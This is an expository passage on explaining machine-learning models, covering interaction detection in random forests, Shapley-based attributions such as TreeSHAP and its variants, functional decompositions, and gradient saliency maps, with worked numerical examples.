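A causal claim like this needs laboratory evidence as well as path frequencies, and whether that evidence shows an interaction can again depend on the scale. Suppose heart cells have an average size of 100, silencing gene A reduces it to 80, and silencing gene B reduces it to 90. Silencing both should give 70 if the effects add, or 72 if they multiply. A measured size of 72 would be an interaction on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one. A result far from both numbers, such as 95, would be much stronger evidence that the genes depend on each other.

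### When path frequencies recover the true rules

To find out when shared paths reveal real interactions, Behr and colleagues assume that the data follow a sum of Boolean rules:

E(Y | X) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · Πₖ 1[Xₖ ≤ γₖ], where k runs over the features in Sⱼ.

Each Sⱼ is a set of features, each with a threshold γₖ, and any ≤ may be a ≥. The rule adds βⱼ to the expected outcome when all its conditions hold and nothing otherwise. An interaction is a set of features in the same rule. Behr and colleagues chose this model because many biological processes switch on at a threshold. It also suits trees, whose leaves have the same form.

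*Depth-weighted prevalence* measures how often features share a path. A random walk starts at the root of a randomly chosen tree and goes left or right at each node with equal probability. Each feature on the path is listed with the direction taken at its first appearance, ignoring splits that reduce impurity by less than a small threshold ε. The prevalence of a set of features with given directions is the probability that the whole set is on the list. A set of s features requires s random choices to go the right way, so its prevalence is at most 2⁻ˢ for any data and any forest. Multiplying the prevalence by 2ˢ gives a score between 0 and 1 that can be compared across sets of different sizes.

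For the AND function with unlimited data, half of the trees start with x₁ and half with x₂. The set {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} has a prevalence of 1/4, which is the maximum for two features. The set {x₁ = 1} has a prevalence of 1/2 in trees that start with x₁ but 1/4 in the others, which reach x₁ only if x₂ is 1. Its average across all trees is 3/8, below the maximum of 1/2 for one feature. The table compares these scores with those for a plain sum of the same two features.

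| Set | Score for AND | Score for x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the sum, every set, including each single feature, reaches the maximum score. The LSSFind algorithm handles this by returning only the smallest sets whose score is close to 1. It returns the pair for AND and the separate features for the sum, a distinction that unsigned co-occurrence misses.

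Behr and colleagues prove that, under their model, a set's score approaches 1 as the sample grows if the set is a rule or a union of rules, and otherwise stays below 1 by a fixed margin. They also show that, with suitable settings, the probability that LSSFind returns exactly the true rules up to a chosen size approaches 1. For small ε, the cut-off does not depend on the sizes of the effects or the positions of the thresholds, so an analyst can learn which features belong together without first estimating either.

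The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The features are independent and uniformly distributed. Because trees respond only to the order of a feature's values, any continuous distribution will do, but independence is essential. Neighbouring genetic variants are strongly correlated, and Behr and colleagues suggest keeping only variants that lie far apart.
- No feature belongs to more than one rule.
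- The outcome is bounded, and the number of relevant features stays fixed as the sample grows. Irrelevant features may become more numerous, as long as the logarithm of their number grows more slowly than the sample.
- Every split is balanced, meaning that each child keeps at least a fixed share of the parent's box.
- The trees get deeper without limit, use all the training cases instead of random samples, and consider a fixed fraction of the features at each split.

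Ordinary forests violate some of these conditions. They usually resample the cases, and iRF by default considers √p of the p features at each split. With 2,500 features, that is 50 candidates, and the fraction shrinks as features are added.

The number of candidate features at each split matters because the trees in a forest should not all split on the same feature first. In the earlier version of AND, where x₂ equals 1 in 60% of cases, every tree starts with x₁ if each split considers both features. The set {x₁ = 1} then reaches the maximum score, and LSSFind returns x₁ alone and discards the pair. With too few candidates, a path may run out of cases before it has tested all the features in a rule. Behr and colleagues calculate that considering about half of the features at each split works best when most features are irrelevant.

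The guaranteed margin between true and false interactions can be very small. With 20 features, ten candidates per split and two rules of two features each, the theorem guarantees only that false interactions score at least 0.01 below 1. With two rules of four features each, the guaranteed margin is less than one millionth. These are worst cases, and the gaps in the table are much wider, but the guarantee weakens quickly as rules include more features.

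The simulations by Behr and colleagues show a similar decline. With 20 features, 1,000 cases and 100 trees, LSSFind almost always recovered a single rule of two, three or four features. It usually recovered two rules of two features, but rarely two rules of three or four. It did worse when rules overlapped or features were correlated. On the more complex problems, iRF did better when the researchers only counted which features appeared in any interaction, while LSSFind did better when they required the exact sets and directions. iRF is therefore more useful to a biologist who wants a short list of genes to study, but the theorem covers LSSFind.

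### Rules that apply to a single case

A rule that holds in the data as a whole may be irrelevant to a particular person. In LocalLSSFind, Vuk and colleagues therefore require an interaction to pass a local test as well as the global one. They follow the person down every tree and calculate the share of trees in which that person's path contains the set with the same directions.

In the AND example, the case (1, 1) meets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 in every tree, so the local share is 1. The case (1, 0) never takes the branch x₂ = 1, so its local share is 0. Under the assumptions of Behr and colleagues, Vuk and colleagues prove that the method returns exactly the rules whose conditions the case satisfies, with probability approaching 1 as the training sample grows.

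This definition of local relevance can leave out the reason for an output. The output for (1, 0) is 0 because x₂ is 0, but the method returns no interaction because the rule does not hold. If a bank approves a loan only when income and savings are both high, a rejected applicant with low savings could not learn from the list of satisfied rules which condition failed.

Vuk and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 features and one or two rules of two to four features. They trained forests of 500 trees on 1,000 or 10,000 cases and set the thresholds so that each rule held for about half of the 100 test cases. The local share was often close to 1 for rules that held and mostly close to 0 for rules that did not, and the separation was clearer with one rule and with more data. For rules of four features, adding the local share sometimes made the ranking worse than using the global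 score alone, because few training cases follow the same long path as the test case. Adding it helped consistently when the global score alone ranked the right rules in the top ten at least 40% of the time.

Vuk and colleagues also compared their method, LocalLSSFind, with TreeSHAP, which can assign Shapley-based scores to interactions as well as to single features. TreeSHAP did not reliably pick out the rules that held for a test case, even though only LocalLSSFind had to get the directions of the interactions right.

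The definitions account for much of this result. In the simulation with two-feature rules, each condition holds with probability about 0.71. For independent features and a perfectly fitted rule, the pairwise Shapley interaction is 0.09 when both conditions hold, −0.21 when one fails and 0.50 when both fail. The interaction measures a departure from the average case, which is smallest where the rule applies. The experiment therefore shows that TreeSHAP is the wrong tool for finding satisfied rules, but not that its scores describe the forest incorrectly. The data also came from the model LocalLSSFind was designed for.

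Vuk and colleagues computed local scores for a forest trained on 3,373 defendants in Florida to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, had given them a high score for violent reoffending. The forest gave two people the same probability of 84%. For one, a 23-year-old man with four prior offences, the combination of young age and many prior offences scored high. For the other, a 35-year-old woman with thirteen prior offences, no combination of age and prior offences stood out. The explanation is plausible, since four offences are more unusual at 23 than at 50, but no one knows the true rules here. The forest also predicts the output of another scoring system, so the result is not evidence of what makes people reoffend.

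Age and prior offences are also unlikely to be independent, because older people have had more time to commit offences. Vuk and colleagues expect the method to perform worse as correlations grow, and they suggest removing the correlations first. As an extreme case, suppose the outcome is the AND of x₁ and x₂, and the table also contains x₃, an exact copy of x₁. Half of the trees will use the copy, so the score of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} falls from 1 to 0.5. The interaction is as strong as before, but its score is now divided between two pairs, neither of which passes a cut-off near 1.

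### Exclusive-or and the greedy search

All these methods can find only interactions that the trees have captured. Exclusive-or is a *pure interaction*, meaning that neither feature has any average effect on its own. With four equally likely inputs, half of the cases have y = 1, so the variance at the root is 0.25. A split on x₁ leaves the variance at 0.25, because half of the cases in each resulting node still have y = 1. Splitting each node on x₂ would then remove all the variance, but a greedy search compares only immediate gains.

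If the table also contains 18 irrelevant features, all 20 have a true gain of zero at the root, so the first split is chosen by chance. About one tree in ten starts with x₁ or x₂ when all the features are continuous. The proportion is lower when x₁ and x₂ are binary and the others are continuous, because the search favours features with many distinct values.

One chance split is enough to reveal the interaction, even at the wrong threshold. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 when exactly one of them exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tree happens to split on x₁ at 0.3. In the left node, x₁ is always below 0.5, so a split on x₂ at 0.5 removes all of the variance in y, which is 0.25. In the right node, x₁ exceeds 0.5 in 5/7 of the cases, and the same split reduces the variance by about 0.05. Both gains are easy to detect in a reasonably large node.

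A tree may run out of cases before it splits on x₁ or x₂. If each split is equally likely to use any of 20 features, it has a 10% chance of using one of these two, and a path has a 41% chance of doing so within its first five splits. With 200 features, those chances fall to 1% and 5%. After five even splits, a sample of 1,000 has shrunk to about 31 cases per node. A forest can therefore detect some of an exclusive-or between x₁ and x₂ when there are 20 features, but miss nearly all of it when there are 200.

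Growing trees differently can improve these odds. A search that rates each split by the impurity left after the best following split would find exclusive-or at the root, but it has to examine 190 pairs of features when there are 20 and 499,500 when there are 1,000, each with many combinations of thresholds. Choosing some splits at random takes less computation and prevents irrelevant features with many thresholds from winning every time. However, Behr and colleagues point out that if features are chosen almost completely at random, path frequencies carry no information about the outcome. The reweighting in iRF is a compromise. If a few trees split on x₁ by chance, x₂ gets a large MDI from the splits below, and x₂ is a candidate for splits more often in the next forest.

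The recovery theorems don't apply to this problem because they assume that no two rules share a feature. Written as Boolean rules, exclusive-or needs one rule for "x₁ high and x₂ low" and another for "x₁ low and x₂ high", and both use the same features. Behr and colleagues show why the assumption matters with the opposite function, which is 1 when both features are low or both are high. This function can be written as the sum of a rule for each of those cases, or as 1 minus the two rules for exclusive-or. It therefore has two different lists of signed interactions, and no amount of data could determine which list is correct.

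When a forest completely misses an exclusive-or between two features, its paths contain no sign of the interaction. The paths reflect the forest's function accurately, because that function lacks the interaction too, but anyone who reads them as a description of the data would wrongly conclude that the two features are irrelevant.

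## Dividing one tree prediction among its variables

An applicant may want to know how far each feature moved their predicted risk of default, which a list of satisfied rules does not measure. Several methods subtract the model's average output from its output for one case and divide the difference among the features. If the model puts the applicant's risk at 30% and the average is 12%, the methods divide 18 percentage points, and they often disagree about each feature's share.

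### Credit along the decision path

The Saabas method, an unpublished proposal named after its author, follows a case down the tree and credits the feature used at each split with the resulting change in the node average. For the case (1, 1) in the AND tree, the contributions are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The scores are complete because the changes along a path add up to the leaf value minus the root average. Li and colleagues used these contributions to correct MDI.

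The credit a feature gets depends on where its split falls in the tree. For example, a tree might compute the AND of ten independent binary features, each with a 50% chance of being 1. When all ten are 1, the node average doubles at every split, from 1/1024 at the root to 1 at the leaf. The last feature on the path therefore gets 512 times as much credit as the first, although all ten have the same role. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe this as a strong bias that depends on a feature's distance from the root.

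The bias can even lower a feature's score when the feature becomes more important. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough, where the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The first tree returns 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. It splits on fever first, so the average prediction for a patient with both symptoms goes from 20 to 40 to 80. Fever gets the first increase, 20, and cough gets the second, 40. The second tree adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, which makes cough the better first split. The average now goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so fever gets 40 and cough's score falls from 40 to 25, even though cough now matters more.

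### Averaging over all orders

The *Shapley value* removes the dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In this use, the players are the n features, and v(S) is the expected output of the model when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

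where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

For the second fever tree, v is 25 with nothing known, 50 with only the cough known, 45 with only the fever known and 90 with both. Revealing the cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 35. Fever adds 20 or 40 and gets 30. Each symptom gets 30 in the first tree, so only cough's score has changed, rising by 5.

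Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features. Features with interchangeable roles get equal scores. A feature that never changes v gets zero. The scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores for each game, so software can score each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results. Without the first property, other formulas also qualify, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight.

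The theorem and the Shapley formula take v as given. But a model needs all its inputs to produce an output, so computing v(S) requires choosing what to put in place of the unknown ones. Most disagreements about explaining trees are about this choice.

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether people find the result natural. They showed 34 people the first fever tree and asked them to divide the rise from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division, and few people chose the Saabas division. This is evidence of plausibility, since the participants judged which division of credit seemed fair.

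The Saabas method uses the same differences as the Shapley value but only one order per tree. Lundberg and colleagues note that Saabas scores converge to the Shapley values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees on binary features, where all orders occur. Practical ensembles are finite, and greedy search makes some orders more common than others.

### Two ways to handle unknown features

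*Path-dependent TreeSHAP* computes v(S) from the tree itself. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases at that node. For the case (1, 1) in the AND tree, this gives v(1) = v(2) = 0.5. Each feature therefore gets 0.375, whereas the Saabas method gives them 0.25 and 0.5.

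Repeating the recursion for every set of features takes a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ for n features, which is impractical for 100 features. The algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues obtains the same scores in one pass through each tree. As it descends, it records what proportion of the sets of each size would lead into the current branch, keeping the sizes separate because the Shapley weights depend on them. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, the running time grows with T·L·D². Explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 on 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

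*Interventional TreeSHAP* fills in the unknown features with values from a background dataset. For B background cases z, it computes

v(S) = (1/B)·Σ f(x_S, z₋S),

where x_S are the values of the explained case for the features in S, and z₋S are the background case's values for all the others. This formula uses only the outputs of f, so the scores are implementation invariant. Its cost grows with T·L·B for each explained case, which tempts users to keep the background small. The TreeSHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 cases, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, and the variance of the error is inversely proportional to that number.

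Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, timed both versions on an ensemble of 20 trees of depth 5, using the same 8,000 cases as background and as the cases to explain. The interventional version took about 295 seconds and the path-dependent version 0.09 seconds. Their algorithm, FastPD, took 1.3 seconds to compute the same averages as the interventional version. It sends the background cases through each tree once, records how many would reach each leaf if splits on a given set of features were ignored, and reuses these counts for every explanation. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features on a path, so FastPD suits shallow trees.

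The CatBoost library grows symmetric trees, in which all nodes on a level use the same feature and threshold. For these trees, *On marginal feature attributions* gives a formula for calculating the interventional scores of every leaf in advance from the share of training cases in each leaf. Explaining a case then requires only one table lookup per tree.

### Two trees with the same outputs

The path-dependent version is faster, but its scores depend on how the trees arrange their splits. *On marginal feature attributions* demonstrates this with a function of two features that can each be low or high:

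| Input | Share of cases | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ low, x₂ low | 0.33 | 2.03 |
| x₁ high, x₂ low | 0.01 | 2.03 |
| x₁ low, x₂ high | 0.27 | 1 |
| x₁ high, x₂ high | 0.39 | 2 |

Tree T₁ splits on x₂ at the root and on x₁ only where x₂ is high. Tree T₂ splits on x₁ at the root and on x₂ in both branches. The two trees return the same output for every input. A greedy search could produce either one, because the first split leaves a variance of 0.160 in T₁ and 0.158 in T₂, and a slightly different training sample could change which split the search picks first.

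Consider a case with x₁ low and x₂ high. Its output is 1 and the average output is 1.74, so the scores have to add up to −0.74. In T₁, if only x₁ is known, the recursion averages over the root split:

v(1) = 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35.

If only x₂ is known, it follows the high branch and averages over the split on x₁ there:

v(2) = (0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2)/0.66 = 1.59.

In T₂, the two features swap positions, with x₁ at the root. When x₁ is known, the recursion follows the low branch and averages over x₂, which gives (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1)/0.60 = 1.57. When x₂ is known, it averages over the root split, which gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.40. The interventional version uses the overall shares of low and high values for the unknown feature in every tree. The table also shows the true conditional expectations, assuming that it matters only whether a value is low or high, not what the exact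 value is.

| Calculation | v(1) | v(2) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, T₁ | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, T₂ | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Going by the size of the scores, x₁ is the main reason for the low output in T₁, but x₂ is the main reason in T₂. This reversal affects all the cases in that box, 27% of the data. The Saabas scores for x₁ and x₂ differ even more between the trees, at −0.59 and −0.15 in T₁ and −0.17 and −0.57 in T₂. Averaging over orders therefore reduces the dependence on the tree but does not remove it.

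The first two columns of numbers show where the remaining dependence comes from. In each tree, the recursion returns the conditional expectation for the feature at the root and the interventional average for the other feature. When the known feature is at the root, the recursion discards the training cases on the other side of that split, so the weights further down reflect the correlation between the features. When the known feature is below an unknown one, the weights at the root come from all the training cases and do not depend on the known value. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore mixes two definitions of v, and the order of the splits determines the mixture. The two definitions coincide if the features are independent.

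### The recursion is not a conditional expectation

Lundberg and colleagues presented the recursion in 2018 as an estimate of the conditional expectation E[f(x) | x_S]. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, refute this with six cases and two binary features. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree splits on x₁ first and then on x₂. Of the three cases with x₂ = 0, two have x₁ = 0, so

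E[f | x₂ = 0] = ⅔·f(0, 0) + ⅓·f(1, 0).

The recursion starts at the root, where x₁ is unknown and three cases go each way, so it weights both outputs by ½. If f(0, 0) is 1 and f(1, 0) is 0, it returns 0.5 instead of the correct 0.67. A tree that split on x₂ first would give 0.67.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values from the conditional expectations in a dataset is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to some difficult combinatorial problems. Researchers do not expect a fast exact algorithm for such problems to exist, so a better recursion probably would not solve the problem in general. Exact computation is fast, however, for trees with independent features.

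Liu and colleagues show that the recursion can also give a score the wrong sign. In their example, the output is 10 when two features, x₁ and x₂, are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20% of cases, both are high in 60%, and the other two combinations have 10% each. The average output is 7, so a case with both features low is 3 above average. Swapping the features changes neither the function nor the data, so each should get half of that difference, 1.5, as it does in the interventional version. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x₁ a score of 4.25 in a tree that splits on x₁ first and −1.25 in a tree that splits on x₂ first. More data does not correct the error, because the scores converge to these values as the sample grows.

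The error also appears in fitted ensembles. In simulations by Liu and colleagues using two features with a correlation of only 0.3, the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink as the sample grew, whereas the error of FastPD fell substantially. Two analysts could report different "SHAP values" for the same model if they use different software. XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version, while the separate SHAP library used the interventional one by default in 2023.

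### Marginal and conditional values

Even without the flawed recursion, v has two defensible definitions. *Marginal* values, which interventional TreeSHAP estimates, average over the unknown features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. *Conditional* values average only over cases that match the known features. As Chen and colleagues showed with a body mass index example, conditional values can credit a feature that the model never receives. The weakness of marginal values is that they depend on the model's outputs for inputs that may never occur.

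An extreme example shows both problems. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, and let the model return x₁. For the case (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the conditional scores are 0.25 each, because knowing either feature reveals the output. If the model is changed to return 100 for the input (1, 0), which never occurs, its outputs for actual cases and the conditional scores stay the same. But the marginal scores become 25.25 and −24.75, because v(1) includes the combination of x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. A random forest could not return 100 here, because its leaf values are averages of training targets, but a boosted sum of trees can fall outside the range of its training targets.

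The effect is milder in the earlier two-tree example. For a case with both features high, the marginal v(1) puts 34% of its weight on the box with x₁ high and x₂ low. Only 2.5% of the cases with x₁ high are in that box, so a leaf fitted to very few cases can strongly influence the explanation.

Defenders of marginal values answer that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is part of the function. Liu and colleagues argue that someone who wants to understand a trained model may well be interested in how it behaves outside the training data. They also agree with Janzing and colleagues, who defend marginal values on causal grounds because changing one of a model's inputs does not change the others, however strongly they are correlated in the population. A lender in the United States has to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and a factor the calculation did not use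 does not belong on that list. This favours marginal values for explaining the function.

The argument is weaker when the goal is to learn about the data. Liu and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, the data alone cannot determine the marginal values of the true relationship, because no one has observed the outcome for combinations of feature values that are missing from the data. Estimating them requires further assumptions, such as a parametric model. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, FastPD accurately recovered a feature's effect in the fitted ensemble, but that effect differed from the one in the formula that generated the data. Conditional values avoid combinations that never occur, but they are hard to estimate and spread credit across features that carry the same information.

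*On marginal feature attributions* describes a compromise that groups strongly dependent features and treats each group as one player. In the example with the copy, the pair then gets 0.5 under both definitions, and the output of 100 has no effect because x₁ and x₂ always change together. But the explanation no longer shows which of the two features the model uses.

### Interactions hidden in a single score

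A Shapley score combines a feature's separate effect with its share of any joint effects, and the two can cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example with v(∅) = 5, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 3 and v(1, 2) = 12. Knowing x₁ alone raises the expected output by 5, and knowing x₂ alone lowers it by 2. If these effects were additive, knowing both would give 8, but the output is 12, so the interaction is 4. The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each separate effect, which gives 7 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The score makes x₂ appear irrelevant even though it affects the output both alone and jointly with x₁.

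The *Shapley interaction index* measures joint effects directly. For a pair of features i and j, it is

I(i, j) = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!]·[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)],

where S runs over the sets that contain neither feature. The second bracket is the measure of interaction from the previous section, applied to expected outputs. Lundberg and colleagues compute it for trees by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as known and once as unknown. They assign half of each interaction to each member of the pair and treat the rest of a feature's Shapley value as its main effect.

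*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which extends the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP to groups of features of any size. The algorithm treats each leaf as a separate rule. When no features are known, a leaf contributes its value times the product of the branch shares on its path. Revealing a feature multiplies this contribution by 0 if the case fails any of the rule's conditions on that feature. Otherwise, it divides the contribution by the branch shares of that feature's splits on the path. Because every step is a multiplication, the algorithm can store the results for many sets of features in the coefficients of a polynomial and compute all the interactions in one pass through the tree.

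Muschalik and colleagues apply it to a model of house prices in California. For one prediction, ordinary TreeSHAP gives latitude a positive score. When pairs are included, most of this credit moves to the interaction between latitude and longitude. The prediction depends on the exact location, which neither coordinate describes alone, so the latitude score could wrongly suggest that the model predicts higher prices simply for being further north or south.

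Because TreeSHAP-IQ uses the path-dependent v, its interactions also depend on how the tree is arranged. In the two-tree example, the interaction for the case with x₁ low and x₂ high is −0.20 in T₁ and −0.23 in T₂, but −0.01 with the interventional v. x₁ affects the output only when x₂ is high, so the features do work together even though this last value is near zero. For a case with both features high, the interventional interaction is 0.33. The index compares expected outputs for one case, which is also why TreeSHAP did poorly compared with LocalLSSFind at finding satisfied rules.

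### Decomposing the whole function

A *functional decomposition* writes the model as a sum of components:

f(x) = m₀ + Σ mⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ mⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …,

with a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on. Because each component is a function, it shows how an effect varies over all values of a feature, as well as its size for one case. But many different sets of components have the same sum, so the decomposition needs an additional rule to make it unique.

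Liu and colleagues require the components for a set S and all its subsets to add up to the interventional v(S). In their example, this gives m₀ = 5, m₁ = 5, m₂ = −2 and m₁₂ = 4. The Shapley value of a feature is its main effect plus half of each interaction with one other feature, a third of each interaction with two others, and so on. Different components can give the same Shapley values, so the components cannot be recovered from the Shapley values alone.

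In a FastPD decomposition of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the interaction between age and family relationship slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age and was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. An older algorithm that uses the path-dependent averages showed no effect for either group. In 33 of 96 benchmark datasets, the older algorithm's importance values for the leading components differed from the FastPD results by more than 30%. Using only 100 background cases caused differences that large in nine datasets.

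TreeHFD, an algorithm published in October 2025, estimates another decomposition for tree ensembles, called the Hoeffding decomposition. Each component must be uncorrelated, under the actual distribution of the data, with every function of a smaller subset of its features. With two features, the constant and the main effects then form the additive approximation to the model with the lowest squared error, and the interaction is the remainder.

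The choice of rule can change the components considerably. In the example where the output is 10 if both features are low or both are high, the prediction for a case with both low is 3 above average. Liu and colleagues' rule divides this into a main effect of −7.5 for each feature and an interaction of 18. The Hoeffding rule gives main effects of about −1.3 each and an interaction of 5.6. Both sets add up to 3, and both give each feature a score of 1.5 if the interaction is split equally. Liu and colleagues' components describe what happens when the model receives artificial combinations of features, while the Hoeffding components describe how well separate effects can account for its outputs on realistic cases.

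The Hoeffding decomposition addresses the objections to both marginal and conditional values. It uses only combinations of feature values that occur in the data and, as long as the decomposition is unique, assigns a component of zero to any feature the model never uses. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the decomposition is not unique, because any function of x₁ is also a function of x₂.

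## The input gradient as a measure of local sensitivity

For neural networks, the simplest attribution is the input gradient from the first section,

∇S(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂xₙ),

where S is the output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, trace the method to work by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010, and its use on deep networks to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman in 2013. A saliency map usually shows only the gradient's absolute values. A colour image has three values per pixel, which the software combines, for example by adding their magnitudes. The map discards the sign, so a bright spot can mark a pixel that raises the class score or one that lowers it.

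### Exact for a linear model, local for any other

The gradient of a linear model S(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ is (θ₁, …, θₙ) at every input. Together with the constant θ₀, it describes the model completely. For any other model, it gives the slopes of the linear function that touches S at one input x₀:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀)·(x − x₀).

The earlier network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) outputs 1 and has gradient (1, −1) at (3, 1). The linear function is therefore 1 + (x₁ − 3) − (x₂ − 1), or x₁ − x₂ − 1. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so this formula is exact throughout the piece that contains (3, 1). It can fail outside that piece, as at (1, 1), where it gives −1 but the network outputs 0. The gradient does not show how far the piece extends, and in a large network even a slight change to an image may cross into another piece.

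### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures *sensitivity*, or how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. People who ask why a model gave a certain output often want to know a feature's *contribution*, or how much of the output is due to the feature's actual value.

Suppose a linear credit score adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 5 points for every year at the current address. For an applicant with an income of $60,000 and one year at the address, income contributes 120 points and time at the address contributes 5, even though the gradient, (2, 5), is larger for time at the address. The gradient also depends on the units, because measuring income in dollars reduces its slope from 2 to 0.002.

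*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 120 and 5 here, whatever the unit of income. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that for linear models this product is the exact contribution of each pixel. But it is exact only relative to an input of zero, and the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a linear model of ice-cream sales adds 2 units per degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets a score of 40. If the temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit instead, the same day is 68 °F and gets a score of about 76, although the predictions are identical. In images that code black as 0, black pixels always score zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

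In a non-linear network, the product of gradient and input extends the local slopes to zero, where they may no longer apply. At (3, 1), the two inputs of f get scores of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, although f rises only from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1).

Gradient times input often produces clearer pictures than the gradient alone, but this is weak evidence for the method. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability* that the input acts as a filter independent of the model. The outlines in the map may therefore come from the photograph.

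### Saturation

Nielsen and colleagues use a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to illustrate a further problem. Its output rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly measures local sensitivity, because raising x to 2.1 doesn't change the output. But it is wrong as a measure of x's contribution, since the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell from 2 to 0. The slope at x = 2 doesn't reflect the output's rise between 0 and 2. Integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, accounts for this rise by averaging the slopes between a baseline and the input.

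*Saliency Maps* describes a version with two features, which can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), both slopes are zero, and setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output falls only if both change. A network that recognises a bicycle from either wheel could behave this way, and its saliency map could then leave out both wheels.

Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Differentiating the logits instead avoids this shrinkage but has a different defect.

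### Which output to differentiate

Suppose one classifier has the logits (x₁, 0) for its two classes, and another has the logits (x₁ + 10x₂, 10x₂). Softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is x₁ in both cases. The two classifiers therefore give identical probabilities for every input, and x₂ has no effect on them. But the gradient of the first logit is (1, 0) in the first classifier and (1, 10) in the second. A saliency map based on this gradient would show x₂ as ten times as important as x₁ in the second classifier.

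Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every logit's gradient. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. This is compatible with implementation invariance, because the classifiers with and without g compute different logits. But a logit gradient can therefore describe something that has no effect on the classification.

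One remedy is to differentiate the difference between two logits, which gives (1, 0) for both classifiers. Another is to differentiate the logarithm of a class probability. If fᵢ is the logit of class i, the gradient is

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ,

and a shared function g cancels. For the first class, both classifiers then have the gradient (1 − p₁)·(1, 0).

The gradient of the log-probability can still saturate, because its factor 1 − p₁ shrinks as p₁ approaches 1. At x₁ = 7, the gradient is only (0.0009, 0), and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can easily dominate such small values. The gradient of the logit difference does not shrink in this way, but with more than two classes, someone has to choose which class to compare against. The features that distinguish a greyhound from a whippet differ from those that distinguish it from a cat.

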